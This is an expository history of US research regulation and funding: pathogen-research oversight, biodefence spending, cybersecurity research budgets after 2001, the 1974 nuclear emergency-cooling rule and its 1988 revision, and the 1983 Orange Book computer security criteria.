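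The select agent list is easy to follow, but it omits any organism that nobody has thought to add. The new policy's definition covers every pathogen, which suits a fast-changing science, but researchers can no longer look up whether an experiment needs permission. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford University who has long called for tighter controls, as saying that the ways officials might apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology said that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that might prevent disease.

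The suspended projects give some idea of whose work the policy disrupts. Forty remained on hold in September 2026, and about half concerned tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic. It may feature so heavily because tuberculosis researchers routinely study drug-resistant strains, and helping a germ resist treatment is one of the seven outcomes. In 2005, both sides of the dispute over the open letter named tuberculosis research as worth protecting. Cobb (2026) says in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the suspensions will continue until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review board. The guidance was due in mid-November 2026.

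### Benefits for natural disease

Supporters of the biodefence programme argue that research on biological weapons also helps against ordinary infections. In *Biodefense Research*, Casadevall, Ehrlich and colleagues (2008) wrote that studies of anthrax toxin had revealed cellular mechanisms that might lead to cancer treatments, and that the programme had built laboratories and trained people who could work on any communicable disease. Their editorial gives examples of these benefits but does not measure them. All five sat on the federal advisory board for biosecurity, and one had commanded the army institute where Ivins worked. Casadevall also criticised federal policy, arguing elsewhere that the select agent rules could hinder the research they were meant to make safe.

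Six years after Fauci promised medical products for two dozen diseases, no company was manufacturing any of them commercially, according to Scientific American. NIAID's Michael Kurilla replied that the country was nevertheless much better off, and pointed to a new anthrax vaccine and a safer smallpox vaccine from the Danish company Bavarian Nordic, both in the last stage of development.

The modern smallpox vaccine, which probably would not exist without the biodefence programme, turned out to be the best evidence for the programme's defenders. It also protects against mpox, a related virus that spreads naturally, although it had seemed useful only against an attack because smallpox no longer exists in nature. American regulators licensed it for both diseases in 2019, and clinics in the United States gave more than a million doses when mpox spread around the world in 2022.

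COVID-19 offers weaker support. Experiments with the live virus require a laboratory of at least biosafety level 3, and the regional laboratories that NIAID had paid for after 2001 did some of them. The country could start this work sooner because the buildings and some trained staff were already there. Yet two-thirds of the people who published COVID-19 papers in 2020 had done no relevant research before. The expansion was also never weighed against the obvious alternative of spending the same billions on naturally occurring infections from the start.

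## American cybersecurity research after 2001

The attacks of September 2001 also made Congress worry about computer networks. Two computer worms, Code Red and Nimda, had spread that year and cost an estimated $3 billion worldwide. The House science committee held several hearings and drafted a bill to fund research and train more researchers. Congress passed it as the *Cyber Security Research and Development Act* (2002), which authorised about $903 million over five years. Roughly two-thirds was for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic computer science in American universities, and the rest for the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

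An American law that authorises spending only sets the sums that Congress may grant later. Congress must then appropriate the money each year in a separate law. It never appropriated the full amounts for this Act, according to the National Research Council's *Toward a Safer and More Secure Cyberspace* (2007).

### What Congress authorised and what agencies spent

The shortfall appeared in the first year. *Cyber Security Research and Development* (2003), the record of a House Committee on Science hearing held six months after the Act became law, puts the National Science Foundation's (NSF) security research programmes at $28 million in 2003, against $47 million authorised. The White House shared responsibility with Congress, requesting $35 million for the same programmes for 2004 when the Act authorised $64 million. The NSF's *Current Authorizations* gives figures for 2006, after the programmes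 had had several years to grow.

| NSF programme | Authorised for 2006 ($ million) | Spent in 2006 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants | 52 | 35 |
| Research centres | 36 | 14 |
| Traineeships for doctoral students | 20 | 10.4 |
| Undergraduate and master's courses | 20 | 25 |

Grants and centres together received 56 percent of their authorised funding in 2006, slightly less than the 60 percent they received in 2003. The grants figure excludes support for some graduate students, but adding traineeships to both the funding received and the funding authorised barely changes the result. Only the courses, which mostly prepare people to run and defend computer systems, received more than the Act authorised. The NSF's research spending still rose. If the two counts are comparable, it went from $28 million to $49 million in three years.

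The standards institute did worse. The Act authorised $275 million over five years for the institute to support fellowships and research partnerships between universities and companies, but in 2003 it had no money to start the partnerships. It had also recently lost funding for a smaller programme, which in September 2001 had awarded $5 million to nine security projects chosen from 133 proposals totalling about $73 million. The funding stopped the following year, and the institute's director told the House committee that some of the projects would never finish.

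The Act also tried to make it easier for established researchers from other fields to move into computer security, by allowing the institute to support them at about the level of a sabbatical salary while they did so. The administration requested nothing for these fellowships in 2004, and a Defense Department programme that retrained researchers for the field ended in 2003. This was probably a poor place to save money, because the field could not grow quickly without people from elsewhere, and newcomers who lack background knowledge tend to do weaker work. The NSF estimated that American universities awarded only about seven doctorates in cybersecurity a year.

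### The 2005 review

In February 2005 the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee, a group of technology executives and professors, concluded in *Cyber Security* that the government was spending too little on fundamental research into the security of civilian computers. It also concluded that the government's research money was moving towards short-term and secret work.

The committee's best evidence came from Cyber Trust, the NSF's main programme for security research. In 2004 the programme received 390 proposals and funded 32 of them, or 8 percent, with $31 million. Most of the successful applicants received much less than they had requested. The NSF's scientific reviewers had judged at least 25 percent of the proposals, or about 98, worthy of support, so the programme turned away some 65 that met their standard. The reviewers' judgements are stronger evidence of underfunding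 than the low success rate alone, because a new programme attracts hasty and relabelled applications.

The committee asked for another $90 million a year for the NSF's work on civilian security, which would have roughly quadrupled Cyber Trust. It warned against taking the money from other computer science, where only 16 percent of grant proposals were funded and where work on algorithms and programming languages often improved security as well. Several members were computer scientists whose field stood to gain, as did the signatories of the microbiologists' letter that same winter. The request came at a bad time, because Congress had just cut the NSF's whole budget for the year by more than $60 million, according to Nextgov's *Advisory panel recommends more federal R&D spending* (2005).

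Other agencies spent substantial sums on security research, but little of the money went to open, long-term work. The table shows the committee's figures for 2004. DARPA is the Defense Department's advanced research agency, and the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own.

| Agency | Security research, 2004 ($ million) | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
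| NSF | 76, including education | All unclassified and mostly in universities |
| DARPA | 40 to 150 | Little or no fundamental research, and more of it secret than before |
| NSA | about 50 | About 20 percent fundamental, 6 percent in universities |
| Department of Homeland Security | 18 | $1.5 million for long-term research |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | 9.7 | Mainly short-term |

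The Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created in response to the September 2001 attacks, spent less than 2 percent of its science and technology budget on cybersecurity research, and about 8 percent of that share went to long-term work. The change at DARPA mattered more because the agency had long funded a great deal of open research with horizons of over five years and had helped build the academic field. House Committee on Science staff found that DARPA's security programme shrank from about $90 million in 2000 to $30 million in 2003. The NSF's later increase of $21 million would have replaced about a third of that loss.

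These budget figures are rough. Despite what it called lengthy efforts, the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee could only estimate that fundamental civilian work received between 10 and 25 percent of federal spending on security research. The range for DARPA is wide enough to be consistent with either a large rise or a large fall. However, DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, had told Congress that more of the agency's work was becoming secret, so the direction of the change is fairly clear.

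The committee also estimated that American universities employed fewer than 250 active cybersecurity specialists, many without formal training or much experience. A group of that size can study only a few topics well and can't teach many students. The committee wanted the number to double by 2010. It argued that steady funding mattered as much as generous funding, because few people will build a career on a programme that may disappear.

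### Why the agencies bought short-term and secret work

Tether gave the House committee a reasonable military argument for secrecy. American forces were coming to depend on networks that linked soldiers, vehicles and weapons. An enemy would try to bring those networks down, and would find this easier if it knew their weaknesses or how the army meant to protect them. DARPA's job was also to turn discoveries into military capabilities, and only about 5 percent of its research was basic. Tether said that the public budget had fallen partly because large projects had reached their natural end, and that the secret budget, which he offered to show members in private, would look different.

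Tether also said that DARPA was "idea limited" rather than short of money, and that it had funded every idea in the area that had reached it in the past year. Rita Colwell, the director of the NSF, told the same hearing that her agency had many more good proposals than it could fund. They could both be right, because DARPA was looking for ideas ready for military use, while the NSF's applicants mostly proposed earlier-stage research. But DARPA relied on research funded by the NSF and similar agencies for its ideas, so its shortage of ideas was a reason to give the NSF more money.

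The Department of Homeland Security had its own reasons to favor short-term research. It was ten weeks old at the time of the hearing, and its research arm had to deal with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as well as explosives and computers. The head of that arm, Charles McQueary, described the people who guard the country as his customers and said his staff would respond to their needs. People who had to keep government computers running that year needed a better way to detect intruders right away, and would get little from a safer kind of operating system that might be ready in fifteen years. If an attack succeeded in the meantime, Congress would ask the department what it had done to stop it, but nobody would blame the department for a discovery that was never made.

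Each agency's choice made sense given its duties, but together these choices left fundamental research underfunded. DARPA and Homeland Security could leave it to the NSF, but the Act gave the NSF a leading role in that research without the money for it. Companies had little reason to pay for it either. The President's Information Technology Advisory Committee pointed out that customers cannot easily see the value of preventing an attack, so software companies preferred to add features that customers would pay for.

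Secrecy also limited who could take part in the research. Most academic computer scientists had no security clearance, and many universities regarded secret research as incompatible with their purpose. Secret projects therefore trained fewer new specialists, and outsiders could not check or build on the results. Most of the country's networks belonged to private companies, which seldom benefited from the work. This hurt the military too, because it bought much of the same commercial hardware and software as everybody else.

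One of DARPA's successes shows the value of its earlier openness. In the early 1990s, the agency paid a contractor to protect the White House website. The contractor built a firewall, a program that screens traffic entering and leaving a network, and published its source code. According to Tether, more than a hundred firewall companies grew from that work. If DARPA had classified the project, the White House might have been just as safe, but other people could not have copied the code.

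It is less clear how much of the shift politics caused. DARPA's spending had begun to fall from its 2000 level before the September attacks, and the armed forces would have depended more on networks in any case. The worms were a growing nuisance regardless of political attention to terrorism. That attention probably strengthened the preference for quick results, especially at Homeland Security, which would not have existed without it. It is clearer that attention did not reverse the trend. In the Act itself, Congress had named the lack of long-term funding as a problem, and the president's advisers found the same problem a little over two years later. By then, in contrast, biodefence researchers were receiving more than a billion dollars a year.

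The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents university departments and industrial laboratories, credits the advisers' report, other federal studies and press coverage with helping to persuade Congress to investigate. In May 2005 the House Science Committee (2005) held a hearing on the apparent move away from basic research across computer science. President Bush let the advisory committee lapse that summer and later gave its duties to another council.

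### The 2008 initiative and the "science of security"

Politicians' interest rose again after a series of intrusions into government networks. In January 2008 Bush signed a secret directive that began the Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative. Most of its twelve parts were for defending federal systems, for example by reducing their internet connections and detecting intruders at those that remained. Two parts dealt with research. One required agencies to coordinate their classified and unclassified projects. The other sought "leap-ahead" technologies that would make systems many times more secure and be ready for use within five to ten years.

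This was a longer horizon than Homeland Security had favoured in 2004. Agencies invited ideas from the public, but the government kept most of the initiative secret at first, which made it hard for outside researchers to respond. The White House did not publish a summary of all twelve parts until March 2010. In June 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the country still lacked a prioritised national agenda for cybersecurity research and that the government had no complete record of the projects it was funding. The advisers had complained of poor coordination and unclear budgets five years earlier.

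The next programmes tried to change how researchers worked. Much security research involves finding and repairing a flaw in one system, which gives little evidence of whether the next system will be safe. Officials began to call for a "science of security" with general principles and repeatable experiments. In 2010 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, reported that cybersecurity has no laws of nature like those of physics, partly because people build the systems and attackers adapt to every defence. It nevertheless recommended that the Defense Department support research centres at universities.

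The NSA soon began to fund small research centres, which it called "lablets", at Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Illinois and North Carolina State University. The lablets worked on difficult general problems, such as how to measure security and how to combine secure components without making the whole system insecure, and they published their results openly. The agency had spent only $3 million on academic security research in 2004, but it was now funding, on a small scale, the kind of work that the advisers had wanted.

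In 2017 Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research and Paul van Oorschot of Carleton University reviewed what the movement had achieved. They found little agreement on what a science of security would be. Practices standard in other sciences were still uncommon in security research, and researchers kept repeating the same errors of method. For instance, claims that a measure is necessary for security are often impossible to disprove, because a system that has survived without the measure may not yet have faced an attacker able to exploit its absence. Because there was so little agreement on what "science of security" meant, researchers could easily apply the term to work they were already doing. The review assessed methods and covered the literature selectively, so the lablets may still have moved some researchers to new problems without changing the habits of the field.

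## The 1974 rule for emergency cooling of nuclear reactors

Computer security researchers never agreed on how to measure whether a system was safe, but the US government settled a similar question for nuclear reactors by regulation in 1974. The government told companies which equations to use, although the experiments that could test those equations were still years away. It relaxed the rule in 1988, after more than $1.5 billion of research.

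### What emergency cooling has to do

The uranium fuel in most American power reactors sits in thousands of thin tubes whose walls, called cladding, are made of a zirconium alloy. In the most common design, pumps push water past the tubes at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. If a large pipe breaks, the pressure collapses and much of the water turns to steam and rushes out, which engineers call the blowdown. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first at several percent of the reactor's full power.

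Without water, the cladding heats up quickly. Hot zirconium reacts with steam, which releases hydrogen and more heat and makes the metal brittle. Brittle cladding can shatter, and a heap of fragments is much harder to cool than upright rods, so the fuel may melt. The emergency cooling system has to refill the vessel and cover the fuel with water before this happens.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. By 1966, the AEC had realised that a molten core might escape the containment building around a large reactor (Walker, *Containing the Atom*, 1992). Emergency cooling therefore became the main protection against a disaster, but nobody had tested it under realistic accident conditions. The AEC planned to do so in the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), a small reactor under construction in Idaho.

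LOFT fell years behind schedule because of poor management, a redesign and strict quality rules. The AEC was more interested in breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use. It spent about $23 million a year on safety research for ordinary water-cooled reactors between 1968 and 1971, down from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s. Manufacturers thought their designs were already safe and doubted that much of this research was necessary.

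### The failed tests

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small tests with an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the hot water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure held the emergency water back, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the break without reaching the core.

The equipment was a poor model of a power reactor. It had a single loop of pipes, whereas a real plant has two to four, so the water had fewer ways to get around the break. But the existing calculations had not predicted the result, which made it hard to trust them for a full-sized reactor. Tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory also cast doubt on manufacturers' claim that cladding would survive up to 2,700°F. The cladding became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F or 35 minutes at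 1,950°F.

The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. The *Washington Post* reported the Idaho tests in May 1971, and in June the commission issued interim criteria. These limited the cladding temperature to 2,300°F and required manufacturers to assume that emergency water would not reach the core during the blowdown. Walker concludes that the commission hurried mainly for political reasons. Its own task force had not finished studying the problem, but Congress was about to hold hearings on licensing and more than 50 plant applications were under review. The criteria still had practical effects, such as an estimated 7 or 8 percent cut in peak power at two Florida reactors.

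The controversy also brought in research money. That spring the Idaho contractor had expected to dismiss eight of the twelve people working in support of LOFT. The AEC's chairman now asked the White House budget office for funds "on a crash basis" and got an extra $2 million. An AEC manager told Congress that the commission needed $30 million or $40 million.

### The hearings of 1972 and 1973

The interim criteria did not calm the critics. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969, argued that emergency cooling was likely to fail and called for a halt to new operating licences. The AEC decided to settle the matter for all plants in one national hearing, which ran from January 1972 to July 1973.

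By April 1973 the hearing had taken 122 days and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973). A coalition of opponents had more than 50 of those days to question other parties' witnesses. The staff released internal memoranda, early drafts and secretaries' notes of discussions with consultants. It also put on record the views of two members who largely disagreed with its original position. These disclosures gave outsiders an unusually full picture of what the experts disputed. However, the commission excluded the question of how likely a large pipe break was, and participants had to assume one had happened.

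Ralph Nader, the consumer campaigner, and Friends of the Earth petitioned the commission to shut down 20 plants or reduce their power. It refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal. Writing for the court in *Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth, Petitioners, v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Robinson (1975) observed that most witnesses had considered the interim criteria adequate for the time being. Robinson reasoned that if a regulator had to close plants whenever a witness criticised them, it could never consider stricter rules without calling its existing ones into question.

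### Limits and prescribed methods

The final rule of January 1974 set these limits for a loss-of-coolant accident:

- The hottest cladding may not exceed 2,200°F (about 1,200°C).
- Oxidation may not consume more than 17 percent of the cladding's thickness at any point.
- The reaction with steam may not produce more than 1 percent of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.
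- The core must keep a shape that water can cool, and cooling must continue for as long as the fuel needs it.

The AEC's staff based the new temperature and oxidation limits on experiments with brittle zirconium. The oxidation limit was needed because a long period at a moderate temperature can do as much damage as a short one at a higher temperature, as the Oak Ridge tests had suggested.

A company cannot break a pipe in a working power station to test whether the station meets these limits, so it has to calculate what would happen. Appendix K, an annex to the rule, prescribed how to do the calculation. The table gives some of its requirements from the current text, in eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50*.

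| Part of the calculation | What Appendix K requires | Why this is pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Decay heat | 1.2 times the value in a 1971 draft standard, for a reactor that has run indefinitely, normally at 102 percent of licensed power | The two factors together add about 22 percent |
| Reaction between cladding and steam | A 1962 equation, with unlimited steam | A real reaction may run short of steam |
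| Emergency water injected while steam is driving it out | Subtract all of it | Some may stay in the vessel |
| Fuel that dries out during the blowdown | Assume it does not become wet again until water refloods the core | Returning water could cool it earlier |
| Very slow reflooding | Assume that only steam cools the fuel | Droplets in the steam also remove heat |
| Equipment | Assume the most damaging single failure | Usually more of it would work |

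Each assumption is defensible by itself, but together they describe a very unlikely accident. Suppose a calculation contains five independent assumptions, and each has a one in ten chance of being as bad in a real accident as assumed. The chance that all five would be that bad is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. A plant that passes such a test is probably safe, and the regulator does not have to know the true temperature. But the calculation does not show how large the safety margin is, and it can mislead engineers about what would happen in a real accident.

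Some experts saw from the start that the rule would need changing. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the AEC's panel of outside experts, asked in its *Report on Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1973) for a "living document" that the commission could change on a reasonable time scale. The committee saw some evidence for relaxing the assumptions but wanted more before anyone did so. It also wanted a major part of future research to go into building better cooling systems.

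### LOFT and the research that followed

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975. In the decade after the hearings, the government spent more than $700 million of its reactor regulation budget on emergency cooling research, and other American agencies, companies and foreign governments spent a similar amount. These estimates come from a draft staff paper attached to Minners (1985), *Proposed Revision to the ECCS Rule and Draft Regulatory Guide*. Spending from the regulation budget averaged about $70 million a year, three times what the AEC had spent before the controversy. Prices roughly doubled over the period, so the increase after inflation was closer to 50%, although the earlier figure also covered other safety research on water-cooled reactors.

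The AEC had planned LOFT long before 1971, so the political dispute did not create the project, but it did give the results a clear use, since they could show how pessimistic the rule was. The reactor produced 50 megawatts of heat, about a sixtieth as much as a large plant. Its operators opened fast valves to imitate a broken pipe, injected scaled-down amounts of emergency water and measured the temperature of the cladding.

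LOFT ran its first large-break test with a nuclear core in December 1978, seven years later than the AEC had once planned. In the first two such tests, the fuel dried out but water soon rewetted the whole core, which limited how hot the fuel became. Appendix K did not allow companies to count on this early rewetting. Leach and Linebarger, in *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0*, found that the computer models predicted higher temperatures than the instruments measured. In a harsher test in June 1982, the operators switched off the main pumps within a second of the break. The cladding reached about 1,480°F, roughly 720°F below the legal limit, and the researchers detected no damage to the core.

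According to the draft staff paper, temperatures in LOFT were more than 600°F lower than those calculated with Appendix K's methods. The prescribed decay heat was over 20 percent too high in the early phases of an accident. One of the heat-transfer formulas accepted under Appendix K was too optimistic under some conditions, but the other assumptions more than made up for this error, so the calculation as a whole was still very pessimistic.

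LOFT was too small to show how much emergency water would miss the core in a full-sized reactor, the problem that had caused the alarm in 1970. The United States, Germany and Japan jointly built larger test facilities to find out. By 1988 they had completed one full-scale test of this effect, which showed a larger safety margin than the small-scale tests had suggested.

### The 1988 revision

The NRC first announced plans to revise the rule in December 1978. Three months later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and the staff put the revision aside until July 1981. In 1983 the NRC let companies use statistics to justify relaxing the pessimistic assumptions they had added themselves, but not those that Appendix K required.

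The long, open hearings of 1972 and 1973 had helped expose weaknesses in the evidence, but they also made the rule harder to change, because people were reluctant to reopen the subject. The most common request from companies, contractors and other agencies was that the NRC avoid another such hearing, and many said they would not support a revision that required one.

The NRC's staff considered updating Appendix K's equations one by one, but the rule would have needed amending again whenever research advanced. The staff chose instead to keep the limits unchanged and let companies use realistic calculations, provided they estimated the uncertainty. Minners, who reviewed the draft for the NRC, supported the change but called its treatment of uncertainty a "fatal flaw" because the draft did not specify how cautious a company had to be.

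The final rule, in the Federal Register (1988), required "a high level of probability" that a plant would stay within the limits. The NRC accepted 95 percent as high enough. For temperature, the test is roughly

P(peak cladding temperature ≤ 2,200°F) ≥ 0.95.

Suppose a company's best estimate is 1,600°F, but it has to allow for temperatures up to 2,250°F to reach 95 percent, so its plant fails. If new experiments narrow the uncertainty so that allowing for 2,000°F is enough, the plant passes without any change to its equipment. A company therefore has a reason to pay for research that makes its calculations more accurate.

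One commenter argued that the revision was illegal because its only purpose was to save money, and that there was nothing wrong with large safety margins. The NRC replied that margins should shrink as uncertainty does, and that unnecessary ones use up resources that could improve safety elsewhere. With smaller margins, for instance, some plants could arrange their fuel to reduce radiation damage to the reactor vessel. But the savings clearly mattered too. The NRC estimated that a 5 percent increase in power would be worth between $18 million and $127 million, depending on the plant.

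### Was fourteen years too long?

The rule standardized methods prematurely, before anyone had tested them on a nuclear core. It also required companies to keep using a 1962 equation and a 1971 draft standard after better ones existed. But for almost five of the fourteen years, there was no nuclear LOFT test to justify relaxing the rule. The delay after 1979 is harder to defend, even allowing for Three Mile Island, and it mainly cost money at plants that had to run below their potential.

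The manufacturers were right that emergency cooling had a large safety margin, but they could not prove it in 1974, and the Oak Ridge results had undermined their claims about cladding. The rule's pessimistic assumptions let the government keep licensing reactors without trusting those claims. This was probably a good choice, since losing a few percent of a reactor's power does far less harm than a melted core.

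A stronger criticism is that the rule drew attention to the wrong accident. Large breaks generally produced the highest calculated temperatures, so they determined how plants could run. But at Three Mile Island, the water escaped through a small valve that had stuck open, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling because they misunderstood their instruments. In 1988, the NRC concluded that a large break was so unlikely that the choice between the old and new methods made little difference to public risk. The hearings might have exposed this imbalance if the AEC had let participants discuss probability.

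Several features of the rule and the research made revision possible. The limits were separate from the methods, so the NRC could allow new calculations without weakening the standard that plants had to meet. The NRC had developed two versions of its computer programs, a pessimistic one for licensing and a realistic "best estimate" one, so the science could improve before the rule changed. Experiments could measure cladding temperature, the quantity that the rule limited. Because the rule was an agency regulation, the NRC could amend it after inviting written comments, without a vote in Congress.

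The NRC also reduced opposition by keeping Appendix K as an option, so companies satisfied with their old calculations did not have to pay for new ones. It loosened the rule again in its *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000), which let plants assume less than 102 percent power if they could show that their instruments were accurate enough. The 1962 equation was still in Appendix K in August 2026.

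## The Orange Book: a computer security standard written in 1983

Nine years after the Atomic Energy Commission wrote Appendix K, the US Department of Defense published a standard for computers that handle military secrets. It was officially named the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, but most people called it the Orange Book, after its cover. Pentagon officials pushed for it without an accident or public alarm to prompt them, because they had a practical problem that computer manufacturers were doing little to solve.

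### Different clearances on one machine

Early military computers ran one job at a time in a locked room. In the 1960s, time-sharing let many people use a machine at once from separate terminals. This made far better use of an expensive computer, but it put everybody's data in the same memory. American military information may be unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret, and a person's clearance sets the highest level they may see.

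By 1970 the Air Force's transport command wanted to plan occasional classified missions on mainframes that people with no clearance also used. A Pentagon task force reported that year that nobody could make such a shared system secure with existing technology. Lipner, who worked on the problem for MITRE, a non-profit contractor to the Air Force, and later for a manufacturer, recounts this history in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*.

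A second panel, led by the consultant James Anderson, estimated in 1972 that the lack of secure shared computers was costing the Air Force $100 million a year, and proposed an $8 million research programme. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, report that teams of experts had succeeded every time they tried to break into existing systems. Patching the holes they found was expensive and probably futile. Roger Schell, the Air Force major who had commissioned the panel, thought that a failed break-in proved little, since the attackers might have lacked skill or imagination.

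The panel adopted Schell's idea of a security kernel, a program at the centre of the operating system that controls access to data. The kernel had to check every attempt to read or change data, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to analyse completely. If it worked, mistakes or even sabotage in the rest of the operating system could not expose secrets. The first demonstration kernel had only about 1,000 instructions.

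### The Bell–LaPadula model

Before anyone could check a kernel, they needed an exact definition of what it should enforce. David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE supplied the most influential one between 1972 and 1976. Their model calls users and running programs "subjects" and files "objects", and gives each a security level L. It has two main rules:

- **No reading up.** A subject s may read an object o only if L(s) ≥ L(o).
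- **No writing down.** A subject that is reading an object o₁ may write to another object o₂ only if L(o₂) ≥ L(o₁).

The first rule comes from the handling of paper documents. The second is needed because a program may be less trustworthy than the person running it. Suppose a colonel with top-secret clearance uses a text editor that an enemy agent has altered. The editor can read whatever the colonel can, so it might quietly copy a war plan into an unclassified file. Such a program is called a Trojan horse. The second rule blocks the copying regardless of what the program contains, so nobody has to inspect every program on the machine.

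The table shows how the rules apply when a user with secret clearance is running a program that already has a secret file open for reading.

| Level of another file | Can the program read it? | Can the program write to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Top secret | No | Yes, but only by adding material without seeing the contents |
| Secret | Yes | Yes |
| Confidential | Yes | No |
| Unclassified | Yes | No |

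Bell and LaPadula also stated a "Basic Security Theorem": if a system starts in a state that obeys the rules, and no single step breaks them, the system will always obey them. An evaluator could therefore check a kernel one operation at a time without having to imagine every possible attack. In 1979 Schell told an Air Force audience that a kernel designed to follow such a model was "penetration-proof".

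There were early signs that people would find such rules hard to work with. ADEPT-50, a system the Pentagon used during the Vietnam War, gave each new file the highest sensitivity level and the tightest access restrictions of anything its author had opened in that session. Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that users would create a file, close it and then find they could not open it again. He later became chief scientist of the centre that issued the Orange Book.

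### From building systems to grading products

Schell originally wanted the government to pay for the research and then order secure computers from whoever could build them. The main project was to rebuild Multics, a time-sharing system developed at MIT and sold by Honeywell, around a security kernel. Some senior Air Force officials believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving, and they never fully funded the work. The project collapsed in 1976. ARPA, now called DARPA, kept the research going, and by the late 1970s it was helping to pay for at least four secure operating systems. But research contractors were building them, and nobody had worked out how to get the results into the computers that manufacturers sold.

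Stephen Walker, who had managed this research at ARPA, moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978 and led a change of strategy. The government would publish criteria, manufacturers would design their ordinary products to meet them, and government staff would grade the results. Lipner could not establish exactly what persuaded Walker. Manufacturers certainly disliked the new plan less than building to government specifications. Schaefer also points to the cost of computers made specially for the military, which became hard to maintain once manufacturers discontinued the hardware and the people who understood it moved on.

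Walker proposed putting the evaluation centre in the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency. The obvious alternative was the NSA, but it was used to telling companies exactly what to build and keeping the details secret. When Walker explained his proposal to the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, in August 1980, Inman pounded the desk and said "I will never let that happen". Inman then offered to host the centre, which he had already privately agreed with Walker's superior. The centre opened inside the NSA in 1981 with Schell as deputy director.

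### The classes

The centre circulated a first draft in May 1982 and published the Orange Book on 15 August 1983. The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985) replaced that version and made the criteria an official military standard. The table combines the summary of the classes from the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) with the examples from the 1982 draft, which Schaefer reproduces. Each class includes the requirements of the classes above it in the table.

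| Class | Main requirements | Example in the 1982 draft |
|---|---|---|
| D | None; for products that fail to reach a higher class | None |
| C1 | Users can protect their files from one another | Unix |
| C2 | Logins and records of activity make each user accountable | Security add-ons for IBM mainframes |
| B1 | Data carries a label showing its level, and the system enforces rules based on the labels | A modified version of Honeywell's GCOS |
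| B2 | A formal model of security; the rules cover everything in the system; designers deal with hidden channels between programs | Multics |
| B3 | A mechanism that checks every access, resists tampering and is small enough to analyse | The redesigned Multics that the Air Force never finished |
| A1 | The same functions as B3, plus formal verification of the design | Honeywell's SCOMP |

In the C classes, the owner of a file decides who else may read it. From B1 up, the system also enforces Bell–LaPadula-style mandatory rules that the owner cannot override. The Orange Book expected manufacturers to start at C2 and move up to higher classes. B1 was nicknamed "mandatory access control training wheels" on the assumption that customers would soon demand something better.

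A single scale measured both what a product could do and its assurance, meaning the evidence that it had the security properties claimed for it. A MITRE report proposed that each product's developer choose the requirements for the two separately. Schell replied that procurement officers needed a simple ranking because they were experts in buying, not in comparing technical designs. Schell won, but the ranking had no place for a device with few functions and very strong evidence that they worked. It could also produce absurd results. The 1982 draft gave KVM, a kernel-based system for IBM computers, as an example for A1, but KVM would have got a D under the final text because its kernel could not distinguish individual users inside a shared virtual machine.

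IBM had a similar surprise with RACF, one of the add-ons that the draft had listed under C2. In 1984 it became the only product ever to receive a C1. Lipner remembers the dispute was about whether new files might contain remnants of deleted ones, while Schaefer says it was about whether customers could switch off the activity records. Either way, evaluators had to interpret the final standard's wording without the draft's examples, which had been removed.

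### Why nobody had to prove the running code

Early plans required much more proof. In 1979 Grace Nibaldi of MITRE outlined a scale on which mathematical proof would extend from a system's design to its source code. At the top level, analysts would also examine the compiled program and verify the hardware. The 1982 draft kept part of this as class A2, for systems with verified code. The centre removed A2 in January 1983. According to Schaefer, it made no sense to define a class that was beyond the state of the art and would need redefining if the technology ever caught up.

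A rough calculation shows how far beyond it was. One of the few verification projects that researchers had finished was the Encrypted Packet Interface, a program of just over 4,000 lines. MacKenzie and Pottinger cite a 1987 estimate, based on that project, that highly trained specialists could verify 2 to 6 lines of code a day. SCOMP's kernel had about 10,000 lines. Assuming 250 working days a year, verifying it would have taken between

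10,000 ÷ (6 × 250) ≈ 7 person-years

and

10,000 ÷ (2 × 250) = 20 person-years.

Probably fewer than 200 people could do such work. SCOMP relied on another 10,000 lines of trusted software outside the kernel, which would have doubled the task, and any new version would have required repeating at least some of the work. The estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes that a line in a large program is no harder to verify than a line in a small one. The drafters did not have these figures in 1983, but they had seen projects stall. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, had verified 35 to 40 percent of a kernel before the work stopped.

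The A1 class therefore required "design proof". A company had to show, with the help of approved software, that a formal description of its system was consistent with a model of security. The company did not have to prove that the program running on the machine matched the description.

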